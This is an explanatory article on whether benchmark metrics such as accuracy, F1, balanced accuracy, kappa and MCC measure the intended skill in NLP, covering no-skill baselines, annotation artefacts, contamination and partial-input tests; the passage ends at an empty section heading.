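# Metric validity in NLP evaluation: testing whether accuracy and F1 measure the intended skill

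## What a benchmark score is taken to show

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that builds programs to handle human language, such as by translating it, summarising it or answering questions about it. Researchers mostly compare these programs using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key and a rule for scoring a system's answers. The score is usually a percentage, and people usually take it to measure some skill. If a language model gets 90% on a set of maths problems, most people will conclude that it is good at maths.

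A program that scores 90% on a benchmark sometimes does have the skill the benchmark is meant to test. But it can also reach 90% because most of the items share one answer, because the wording of the items gives the answers away, or because its training text already contained the items. A faulty answer key can also raise or lower the score. The percentage alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so anyone who relies on it needs a way to tell them apart.

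### From skill to claim

Several steps lie between a skill and a claim about it, and each involves a choice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, illustrates these steps with GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems. The skill is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task that stands in for it is answering short word problems. GSM8K's creators collected particular problems (the items) and recorded the right answer to each (the key). The scoring rule is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as the key. People then use the resulting score to support a claim about the skill.

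The inference from a benchmark score to a skill can fail at the first step if people do not agree on what the skill is. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) asked 46 NLP practitioners to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently the field defines various tasks. Ratings for sentiment analysis, which means working out what feeling a text expresses, ranged from 2 to 6. Even a carefully built benchmark can hardly satisfy everyone in that situation.

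The task may also demand more than the named skill. A GSM8K problem takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model can reason correctly and still get the answer wrong because of a multiplication error. GSM8K's creators anticipated this and gave their own model a calculator. The items in a benchmark are also only a sample of those that could have been written. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions borrowed from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on those questions would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. The answer key can also contain mistakes, and exact match gives no credit for a correct answer in an unexpected format.

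People go furthest beyond the evidence in the last step, from score to claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen and colleagues) describes a hypothetical system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One could claim from this score that the system will also do well on textbook linear algebra questions, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The claim about expert reasoning goes much further beyond the evidence and needs far more support. A score too weak to support a broad claim may still be enough for a narrower one. A benchmark's name is not a reliable guide to which claims its scores support. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that model rankings on one well-known test of social bias correlate more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests.

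### Two kinds of test item

Much of the research on misleading scores concerns two formats.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or leaves open another sentence, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It leaves open whether "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", so this pair is labeled "neutral".

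These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the corpus. About 2,500 paid online workers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new captions for each, one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced some 570,000 caption pairs. For the pairs in the test set, four more workers each chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes, including the original writer's, was recorded as the correct answer. All five agreed on only 58% of the pairs checked, and on 2% no label got three votes.

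Some of that disagreement comes from the task itself. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences describe the same sinking; otherwise both can be true. Bowman and colleagues used photo captions partly so that writers and judges would have a single scene in mind. Subramonian and colleagues surveyed practitioners, who were as divided over how clearly the field defines NLI as over how clearly it defines sentiment analysis.

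A multiple-choice question has a stem, which is the question itself, and a list of choices. One choice is the best answer and the others are distractors. According to *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), the format is meant to test whether somebody can understand the question, recall the relevant facts and work out the answer from them. For example, one school-science item has the stem "An exothermic reaction could best be demonstrated with a" and the choices "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle". An exothermic reaction gives off heat, as burning fuel does, and the answer key gives "car engine".

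### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

A simplified, hypothetical NLI test has 100 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the hypothesis in each pair contradicts the premise. Forty of the pairs are contradictions. Their writers often added "not" because it was the quickest way to contradict the premise, so the word appears in 32 of the 40 contradicting hypotheses and in only 6 of the other 60.

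Suppose a program ignores the premise and answers "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "not" and "no contradiction" otherwise. A confusion matrix is a table that compares a program's answers with the answer key. Here "contradiction" is the positive class, the one the program is supposed to identify.

| | Program: "contradiction" | Program: "no contradiction" |
|---|---|---|
| **Key: contradiction (40)** | 32 true positives (TP) | 8 false negatives (FN) |
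| **Key: no contradiction (60)** | 6 false positives (FP) | 54 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of items answered correctly: (32 + 54) / 100, or 86%.

Precision is the share of items marked positive that really are positive. The program marked 38 pairs as contradictions and was right about 32 of them, so its precision is 84%. Recall is the share of positive items that the program marked positive. It found 32 of the 40 contradictions, so its recall is 80%.

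F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which here is 64 / 78, or 82%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. With a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, the ordinary average would be 55%, but F1 is only 18%. The formula leaves out true negatives, so researchers often prefer F1 when positives are rare and a program could get high accuracy just by labeling the many easy negatives correctly. However, a program that answered "contradiction" to every pair in this test would still get an F1 of 57%.

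The "not" program has an accuracy of 86% and an F1 of 82%. Anyone who saw only those figures would conclude that it is decent at detecting contradiction, even though it does not use the premises.

### Artefacts and shortcuts

The example is invented, but real datasets show the same pattern. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock, and the contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that negation words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" are strong signs of contradiction in such data, while a clause about somebody's purpose tends to mark a neutral pair. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also lists "not", "nobody",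 "no" and "never" as the leading cues for contradiction. The invented test exaggerates the pattern, because even the most telling words in the real data are not very frequent. Many small regularities together give away the label, which makes the problem much harder to spot by reading the items.

An artefact is a regularity that predicts the answer but comes from how people made the data. It can arise even when every item is correct. The sentence about the bamboo sticks, for example, is a valid contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the problem is in the distribution, because too many of the contradictions look alike.

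A shortcut is a system's use of an artefact in the data to get answers right without the skill the test is meant to measure. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) retell a laboratory story about rats that found their way through a maze, apparently by telling apart subtle shades of colour despite rats' poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they no longer appeared able to distinguish the colours once the experimenters controlled for odour.

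The car engine question has an artefact too. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave one of Google's Gemini models the four choices without the question. The model picked the engine, reasoning that it was the only one that did not belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, an equally good answer to the question, the model chose the glass bottle.

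### Rival explanations

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because nobody can observe a person's anxiety or reasoning ability directly and check a test against it. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed the problem in a paper that popularized the term "construct validity". A construct is the unobservable attribute that a test is supposed to reflect. Construct validity now means the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named skill.

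Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed starting from the differences between people's scores and asking what accounts for them. Suppose that people who score high on some questionnaire also sweat more when told they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. If it measures ambition, scores should also be related to people's career aims, for instance. If they are not, ambition becomes a poor explanation and the case for anxiety gets stronger. In one of their real examples, which closely resembles the "not" program, scores on a test of reasoning about data depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about.

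Validity is a property of an inference drawn from a score. "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) states, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same benchmark can therefore support one conclusion but not another.

For NLP benchmarks there are four main rivals to the explanation "the system has the skill".

- **Base rates.** The base rate of a class is the share of test items that belong to it. In the invented test 60% of the pairs are not contradictions, so a program that always answers "no contradiction" scores 60%. An accuracy of 86% is 26 points better than that, which is less impressive than 86 points better than nothing.
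- **Cues in the data.** These are the artefacts, such as "not" or the odd one out among the choices.
- **Earlier exposure.** Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text from the web, and that text may include the test items or near copies of them. The usual word for this is contamination. A right answer may then be a memory. Models do significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues think contamination the likely reason.
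- **Errors in the key or the scoring.** These can work in either direction. Balepur and colleagues, whose *BenchMarker* audit covered 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, found that contaminated items tend to raise accuracy and badly written ones tend to lower it, so a score can understate a skill as well as overstate it.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same score. Each can be tested because it predicts a result that the intended skill would not produce. If the "not" program scores 86% because of a cue, removing the cue should sharply lower its accuracy. If the hypotheses are rewritten so that "not" appears in half the contradictions and half the other pairs, the program gets 20 of the 40 contradictions and 30 of the other 60 pairs right, so its accuracy falls to 50%. A system that compares the two sentences should lose very little accuracy. Passing such a test rules out reliance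 on that cue but not on others, and it doesn't show whether the answer key is correct.

Geirhos and colleagues adapt an old maxim from animal psychology and advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut explains the result well enough. This seems right as a rule about the burden of proof, since the person citing the score is making the claim, but it does not establish that the model took the shortcut.

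### Could a system pass without the skill, and did this one?

Even if a system could pass a test without the intended skill, showing that a given model did so takes separate evidence about that model. People often learn that a benchmark is full of artefacts and conclude, without this evidence, that every model with a high score on it got that score without the skill.

The "not" program shows that a system can score 86% on the invented test without any grasp of contradiction. If a language model also scores 86%, the total doesn't show how it did so, but the individual answers might. The program gets the eight contradictions without a "not" wrong, along with the six other pairs that contain one. A model that relies on "not" will miss most of these 14 pairs, whereas a model that compares the two sentences should do about as well on them as on the rest. Almost all the evidence comes from these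 14 pairs, because the shortcut and the skill lead to the same answers on the other 86, but 14 pairs are too few for a confident conclusion.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on a version of the language model RoBERTa that they had trained on SNLI. They picked 300 SNLI pairs whose hypotheses were likely to contain a giveaway, then rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis as it was. A model that ignored premises would have kept predicting the old label. The pairs covered the six possible changes of label, and for five of them the model got between 76% and 90% right. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it got only 42% right. The title's "they don't" is therefore a little strong, but the model was clearly using the premise most of the time, even though artefacts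 in its training data would have let it get many answers right without it.

That result does not necessarily hold for other models. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models given the whole input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. A good result for one model also does not fix the benchmark, because the next model with the same score may have reached it by using the shortcut, and the score alone would not distinguish the two.

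## What a system with no skill would score

Base rates are the easiest of the four rival explanations to check, because doing so takes only the answer key and some arithmetic. A no-skill baseline is the score of a rule that ignores the content of the input, such as always giving the same answer. The best score any such rule can get is the floor for that test, and a system's score is evidence of skill only if it is above that floor.

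The floor depends on the metric as well as the data, and readers usually have to work it out themselves. Published results often use only one metric. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) reviewed results on 2,298 benchmark datasets. Accuracy was the most common metric, and 77% of the datasets had results in only one metric.

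### Floors for accuracy and F1

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and 900 of them are positive. A rule that marks everything positive gets 900 true positives, 100 false positives and no false negatives. Its accuracy is 900/1,000, or 0.90. Its F1 is 1,800/1,900, or 0.95.

The choice of positive class is often arbitrary. One team testing a content filter might call unsafe messages positive, and another might choose safe ones. If the scorer in this example calls the smaller class positive, marking everything positive produces 100 true positives and 900 false positives, for an F1 of 200/1,100, or 0.18. The original rule still gives the common answer every time, but that answer now counts as negative, so its F1 drops to 0.

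Informedness is 0 in all these cases. It is the true positive rate (recall) plus the true negative rate (the share of negative items the system correctly left unmarked), minus 1. Marking everything positive gives 1 + 0 − 1, and marking nothing gives 0 + 1 − 1. A rule that marks items at random, say 30% of them, gets 0.3 + 0.7 − 1 on average.

The F1 of the always-positive rule follows from the base rate, *b*. On a test of *n* items, the rule gets *bn* true positives, (1 − *b*)*n* false positives and no false negatives. Putting these into 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and cancelling *n* gives 2*b* / (2*b* + 1 − *b*), or 2*b* / (1 + *b*). At a base rate of 0.5 this is 0.67, so a system with no skill can score well above one half even on a balanced test. *M-ArtAgent* (2026), which describes a system for finding artistic influences, gives this figure for its own test, where 50% of the items are "yes".

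The table compares four no-skill rules on two tests of 1,000 items. The figures for the random rules are averages.

| Rule | Accuracy, 900 positives | F1, 900 positives | Accuracy, 100 positives | F1, 100 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "positive" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Always "negative" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Random, with "positive" as frequent as in the key | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

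Comparing a system with one of the weaker rules can make it look better, even if unintentionally. *MoVa* (2025), on detecting moral values in text, uses the last rule in the table as its baseline and shows that this rule's F1 equals the base rate. In one of its tasks, on the value of liberty, 19% of the items are positive, so the baseline is 0.19. Marking everything positive would score 0.32. A classifier with an F1 of 0.30 would comfortably beat the baseline but still do worse than marking everything positive.

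With more than two classes, the no-skill rule that scores best on one metric can score worst on another. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), systems read a patient's description of a problem and pick one of five medical specialties. Always answering "Medicine", the most common specialty, gets 23.6% accuracy, while guessing at random with equal probability gets 20.0%. On macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for the five classes, the constant answer gets only 7.6% because its F1 is zero for four of them, while random guessing gets 19.9%. The weakest of the 19 models tested scored about 66% on both metrics, so the choice of no-skill rule did not affect the conclusion in this case.

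### Why marking everything positive maximises F1

The always-positive rule has the highest F1 in both halves of the table. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that this holds at every base rate above zero. Their theorem covers uninformative classifiers, which give every item the same score. Since the scores don't distinguish between items, the only choice left is how many to mark positive.

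Suppose a classifier marks *c* items as positive at random, in a test where *a* items are positive and *b* is the share of positives. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of marked items plus the number of positive items, or *a* + *c*. On average, *cb* of the marked items will be positive, so the expected F1 is 2*cb* / (*a* + *c*). Since *a* and *b* are fixed, this value rises with *c*, and the classifier does best by marking everything. With 100 positives among 1,000 items, marking 100 at random gives an expected F1 of 0.10, marking 500 gives 0.17, and marking all of them gives 0.18.

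This matters in practice because most classifiers produce a probability for each item, and developers choose the threshold above which an item counts as positive. Developers who report F1 often choose the threshold that maximises it. Lipton and colleagues show that this threshold is half the best achievable F1, provided that the probabilities are calibrated (for example, 30% of the items given a probability of 0.3 are positive). A classifier that can reach an F1 of 0.40 should therefore mark items above 0.20 as positive. A classifier that has learned nothing about a label gives every item a probability of *b*, the share of items that are positive. The threshold is then *b* / (1 + *b*), which is lower than *b*, so the classifier marks every item as positive.

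Their case study was a system that tags biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject terms, most of them rare. If the system loses the information that would help it predict the rare terms, tuning for the average F1 across terms makes it apply those terms very often, which few librarians would want. Something similar may be happening in any test where recall is high and precision is close to the base rate. *RiskCueBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot early signs of danger in videos, compares its results with a rule that calls every video risky. Several models did not exceed that rule's F1.

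### A detector that loses to a constant answer

An F1 below the floor does not always mean that a system has no skill. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues built a tool that looks for flaws in multiple-choice questions, and they checked it against human labels before using it to audit benchmarks. One flaw was contamination, which the tool detected by searching the web for each question and having a language model compare the question with the results. Of the 229 questions that people had labeled, 54% were online.

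| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search with GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Always "flawed" | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Always "not flawed" | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best detector has a lower F1 than a rule that calls every question contaminated, but a far higher Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The detector's precision was 0.86, which together with its F1 implies a recall of about 0.56. For every 100 questions, it therefore found roughly 30 of the 54 contaminated ones and wrongly flagged about 5 of the 46 clean ones, which gives an informedness of about 0.45. It clearly distinguishes the two kinds of question but misses many contaminated ones. Those misses lower its F1, which does not count the 41 clean questions it correctly left unflagged. Balepur and colleagues attribute the low recall to Google's programming interface, which returns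 only some of the results a person would see.

If "clean" had been the positive class, the same detector on the same questions would have scored higher than a constant answer on F1 too, at about 0.74 against 0.63.

Accuracy misleads in the opposite direction on another of their tests, which asked whether an exam question broke a given rule of good question writing. Only about 8% of the labels were violations, so always answering "not flawed" gives an accuracy of 0.93. GPT-5 had a lower accuracy, 0.87, but a kappa of 0.30. The open model Gemma-3 27B matched the constant answer's 0.93 but had a kappa of 0.02, presumably because it hardly ever reported a flaw.

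### Subgroups and lucky guesses

A single floor for a whole test can be too low if the test combines groups of items with different base rates. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) therefore allows a separate constant answer for each predefined group.

*What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (Cao, Gang and Veluri, 2026) compares two no-skill rules on Headlines, one of the FLARE financial language tests. Headlines has nine kinds of yes/no question, with 2,283 questions of each kind. Always answering "No" gets 68% accuracy. Giving the more common answer for each kind gets 83%, because for some kinds that answer is "Yes". The prompt names the kind of question, so a system could follow the second rule without reading the headline. On the averaged F1 that FLARE reports, the two rules score 0.5995 and 0.7569. Only four of 34 published model scores are above the higher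 figure.

Nine of the 34 scores are exactly 0.5995. The models that got them may well have been able to answer the questions. FLARE's scoring code counts anything other than the bare word "Yes" as "No", and some models wrote "Yes" twice. Cao and colleagues reran five of the nine and found that none had ever given an answer the code accepted as "Yes". When a score matches a no-skill rule to four decimal places, that is a good reason to look at the raw answers before concluding anything about the model.

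The score for random guessing is an average, so some guessers beat it by luck. Anyone who tries many prompts and reports the best result should compare it with the best score from the same number of random guessers. Yauney and Mimno (2024) calculate this baseline in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*. On 100 questions with two possible answers, one guesser gets 50% on average, and the best of ten gets 57.5% on average. On 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best to reach 57.5%.

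They then tried up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompt for each of six small language models on 16 tasks. In 255 of 288 experiments, the best accuracy was above the ordinary guessing baseline. In 56 of those 255, it was no better than the best of as many random guessers as there were sets tried. This stricter baseline applies only to the items the developer used to pick the prompt. If the developer runs the chosen prompt once on fresh items, the ordinary baseline is the right one.

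### Two formulas called macro-F1

Researchers often use macro-F1 when classes are imbalanced, because it gives rare and common classes equal weight. However, they use the name for two different calculations, which Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages". Averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each class. F1 of averages is the harmonic mean of the mean precision and mean recall across classes.

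Suppose class A has 900 items and class B has 9. A system labels 9 of the A items correctly and the other 891 as B, and it labels all 9 B items correctly.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Class A** | 9/9 = 1.00 | 9/900 = 0.01 | 0.02 |
| **Class B** | 9/900 = 0.01 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0.02 |
| **Average** | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.02 |

Averaged F1, the mean of the per-class F1 scores, is 0.02. The F1 of averages, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, is 0.505, because both averages are 0.505. That looks far too high for a system that got only 18 of 909 items right.

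With two classes, random guessing scores about 0.50 on the F1 of averages, however imbalanced the labels are. The system's score is close to that, so it has shown almost no skill on this metric either. Readers can be misled if they compare a score from one formula with a score or random-guessing baseline from the other.

Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and that the gap can approach 0.5. The gap is large when a system has high precision and low recall on some classes and the reverse on others. In one case they construct, shifting a system's answers towards one class raises the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48, so the formulas rank the two systems differently. They recommend averaged F1 because such shifts affect it less, and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used.

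Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, reviewed 42 papers describing recent competitions at SemEval, an annual NLP event, and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric. One team in 2023 reported that it had developed its system using one of the two macro-F1 formulas before learning that the organisers were using the other.

### Metrics that correct for chance

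Several metrics give every no-skill rule the same known score. They differ in what they correct.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall on each class. With two classes, a constant answer gets a recall of 1 on one class and 0 on the other, so it scores 0.5 whatever the base rate, and favouring the common class gives no advantage. Informedness for two classes is twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, so a constant answer scores 0.

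Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for the matches that would occur if the system gave the same mix of answers at random. This chance accuracy is the share of items the system marked positive times the share that are positive, plus the same product for negatives. Kappa is (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the system's answers and the correct answers, with positives coded as 1 and negatives as 0. It equals (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). It corrects two faults of F1, since it uses the true negatives and stays the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped. If a system always gives the same answer, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

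The next table shows these metrics for the invented program that answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. The first column of scores is for the original test, in which 40% of the pairs are contradictions. The second is for a test in which only 5% are, but the program's recall on the two classes is still 80% and 90%.

| Metric | 40% contradictions | 5% contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.895 |
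| F1 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Informedness | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| MCC | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Only balanced accuracy and informedness stay the same when the base rate changes. A system with no skill has the same expected kappa and MCC at any base rate, but a skilled system's scores on both still depend on the base rate, so it is risky to compare them across tests with different label proportions.

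The program scores 0.70 or more on every metric in the first column, although it never reads the premise. Chance correction removes the credit for rules that ignore the input altogether, but not for rules that use a cue in part of the input.

In *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*, Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language tests, and compared it with a guesser that used only how common each label was. The guesser averaged 45.7% accuracy across the tasks and an informedness of 0.6 on the same 0-to-100 scale. DistilBERT averaged 74.9% accuracy and an informedness of 52.0. On RTE, an NLI task with two labels, its accuracy was 57.6% but its informedness was only 14.7. On MNLI, an NLI task with three labels and therefore a lower guessing floor, its accuracy was 81.4% and its informedness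 was 72.1.

They single out WNLI, another NLI task, where they report an accuracy of 56.3% and an informedness of −43.1. A negative informedness means the system does worse than guessing. They suggest that WNLI is misleading, by design or by accident, because some of its hypotheses also appear in the training data with a different label, and a model that memorised them would get them wrong.

That explanation is plausible, but the two numbers are inconsistent under the usual definition of informedness. An informedness of −43.1 means that the two recalls add up to 56.9%. Accuracy is an average of those recalls weighted by class size, so it can't exceed 56.9% multiplied by the larger class's share of the items. An accuracy of 56.3% would therefore require that share to be about 99%, and a guesser who knew the label frequencies would then be right about 98% of the time. Vickers and colleagues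 report 51.8% for that guesser. Their figures for QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, have a similar problem. Accuracy and informedness are both 77.4, which would require one class to be almost empty. Other rows do fit the definition, including a sentiment task with 90.5% accuracy and an informedness of 81.0. The general lesson about floors still holds, but the WNLI result is not good evidence for it.

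Some researchers also adjust other metrics for what a system with no skill would score. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) adjusts F1 for the score of random guessing, which makes datasets with different label frequencies easier to compare. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* measures how much of a deep-learning system's advantage over a constant answer a simple method can recover. If the constant answer scores 0.60, the simple method 0.80 and the deep-learning system 0.86, the simple method recovers 0.20 of the 0.26, or 77%. This can be more informative than the system's margin over a constant answer, because a constant answer is often easy to beat.

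### The case for balanced accuracy when choosing a judge

A judge model is a language model that grades another system's answers. Developers use judges to estimate, for example, how often each of several chatbots breaks a safety policy. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues, based on the judge's purpose, that developers should choose between judges by balanced accuracy.

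Suppose a chatbot breaks the policy in a share *x* of its answers. The judge will report a share of TPR × *x* + FPR × (1 − *x*), where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of violations it flags and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless answers it flags. If two chatbots' true violation rates differ by 10 percentage points, their reported rates will differ by 10 × (TPR − FPR) points. The multiplier TPR − FPR is called informedness, and ranking judges by it gives the same order as ranking them by balanced accuracy.

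In one of their examples, two judges grade 1,000 answers of which 83 are violations.

| | Violations caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| **Judge B** | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, but Judge A has higher balanced accuracy. Both judges are less accurate than a rule that never reports a violation, which would score 0.92. A true difference of 10 points between chatbots would show up as about 6 points with Judge A and about 5 with Judge B.

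Judge A's extra false alarms also make its estimates noisier, which reduces its advantage. For chatbots with violation rates close to the 8% in this example, the expected difference divided by the sampling noise is nearly the same for both judges. Judge A has a clearer advantage when violations are more common.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 contests in which they used each metric to choose one of three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that would rank five models best in 75% of contests, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. They drew each judge's TPR and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing, which is not typical of the judges a developer would consider. They also assumed that a judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, which they acknowledge is false if a judge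 favours answers from models related to it.

### Choosing by properties or by costs

Other researchers doubt that any metric should be the default. Opitz compares the common ones on five properties, including that correcting a wrong answer never lowers the score, that the score stays the same when class frequencies change, and that random guessing has a known score. Macro recall, which is balanced accuracy extended to any number of classes, has all five. Accuracy has only the first. Kappa and MCC have a fixed score for random guessing, but an extra error can raise them.

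Opitz doesn't name a best metric, arguing that reducing a confusion matrix to one number always discards information. In a 2017 SemEval contest, systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral, and the organisers ranked 37 teams by macro recall. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 88%, 51% and 65% on the three classes. The fifth-placed team had 70%, 64% and 67%, and the highest accuracy of the top eight systems. Someone who wants dependable results on every class might reasonably prefer the fifth-placed system. Opitz recommends reporting both accuracy and macro recall, and accepting several winners if no argument favours a single metric.

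*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) starts from the consequences of errors. A correct decision has no penalty, a false positive has a penalty of *c*, and a false negative has a penalty of 1 − *c*. A system's regret is its average penalty per item. When both errors are equally bad, *c* is one half and accuracy equals 1 minus twice the regret, so the most accurate system also has the lowest regret. If missing a tumour is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, accuracy can favour the wrong system.

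Judge A raises 64 more false alarms than Judge B and misses 16 fewer violations, so it is the better choice if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy counts the two errors equally. Balanced accuracy in effect counts one missed violation as 11 false alarms, because the test set has 11 times as many harmless answers as violations. That ratio may be unrelated to how much harm the errors do in practice. Collot and colleagues' argument justifies using it to compare models, but a company that uses the same judge to block messages would need to consider how much harm each error does in its own case.

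People often do not know those costs in advance. For systems that output probabilities, Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It equals twice the average regret over all values of *c* from 0 to 1 if the user sets the threshold at *c*, which is the best choice when the probabilities are calibrated. They also give a version limited to a plausible range of costs. Both versions require probabilities, so for a system that gives only answers, as many language models do, the confusion matrix is the most useful thing to publish, since readers can apply their own costs to it.

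### When plain accuracy is the right choice

Accuracy is the right metric when the question is how often a system will be correct, the test items resemble those in real use, and all kinds of error are about equally bad. This holds even when one class is much more common than the others. If 90% of real messages are harmless, a filter's accuracy on a test with the same proportion is a fair estimate of how often it will be right, but readers also need to know that a filter that never flags anything would score 90%.

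Accuracy also works well when the classes are equally common, because it then equals balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues consider it suitable for judges that pick the better of two answers, since the labels in such tests are naturally balanced. It similarly suits multiple-choice exams, where the letters A to D are only positions, so there is no positive class and no reason to treat one kind of mistake as worse than another. The floor is 25% with four choices, or slightly more if the correct answer is in one position more often than the others. For a maths test like GSM8K, where the system has to produce a number, the floor is close to zero because a constant answer would rarely be right.

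## Testing with part of the input removed

A partial-input test can detect shortcuts like that of the invented "not" program, which beats every no-skill baseline without reading the premises. The tester withholds a part of the input that the task requires and measures how much of the score remains. That part is usually the premise in NLI, the question in a multiple-choice exam, and the picture in a test about pictures. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they have not read, so a system that is given only hypotheses should do no better than always choosing the most common label. If it does better, the hypotheses contain clues to the correct labels.

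### How to run the test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training item and every test item down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the cut-down training items.
4. Score it on the cut-down test items.

The tester then compares the partial-input model's score with the no-skill baseline and with the score of a model that gets the whole input. A score near the baseline means the partial-input model found no usable cue in the part it saw. A score far above the baseline means this part is enough to predict some of the answers. If the partial-input score is close to the full-input score, a high full-input score is not evidence that a system uses the missing part.

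*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* explains why results are hard to interpret when premises are blanked out for a model trained on whole items. The model has never seen an item without a premise, so its answers may change because it needed the premise or merely because the input differs from its training data. Training a new model on items without premises avoids this problem, but the new model is not the one whose score people want to understand.

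With large language models, testers usually skip the training and write a prompt that leaves out the part in question. This takes much less compute, but the score then depends on the wording of the prompt, and the model has little chance to learn cues specific to the benchmark.

Some models cannot run with part of the input missing, for instance because they answer by selecting words from the passage. For such models, Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, filled the passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. To withhold the question, they paired each passage with a randomly chosen question.

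### What the hypotheses gave away

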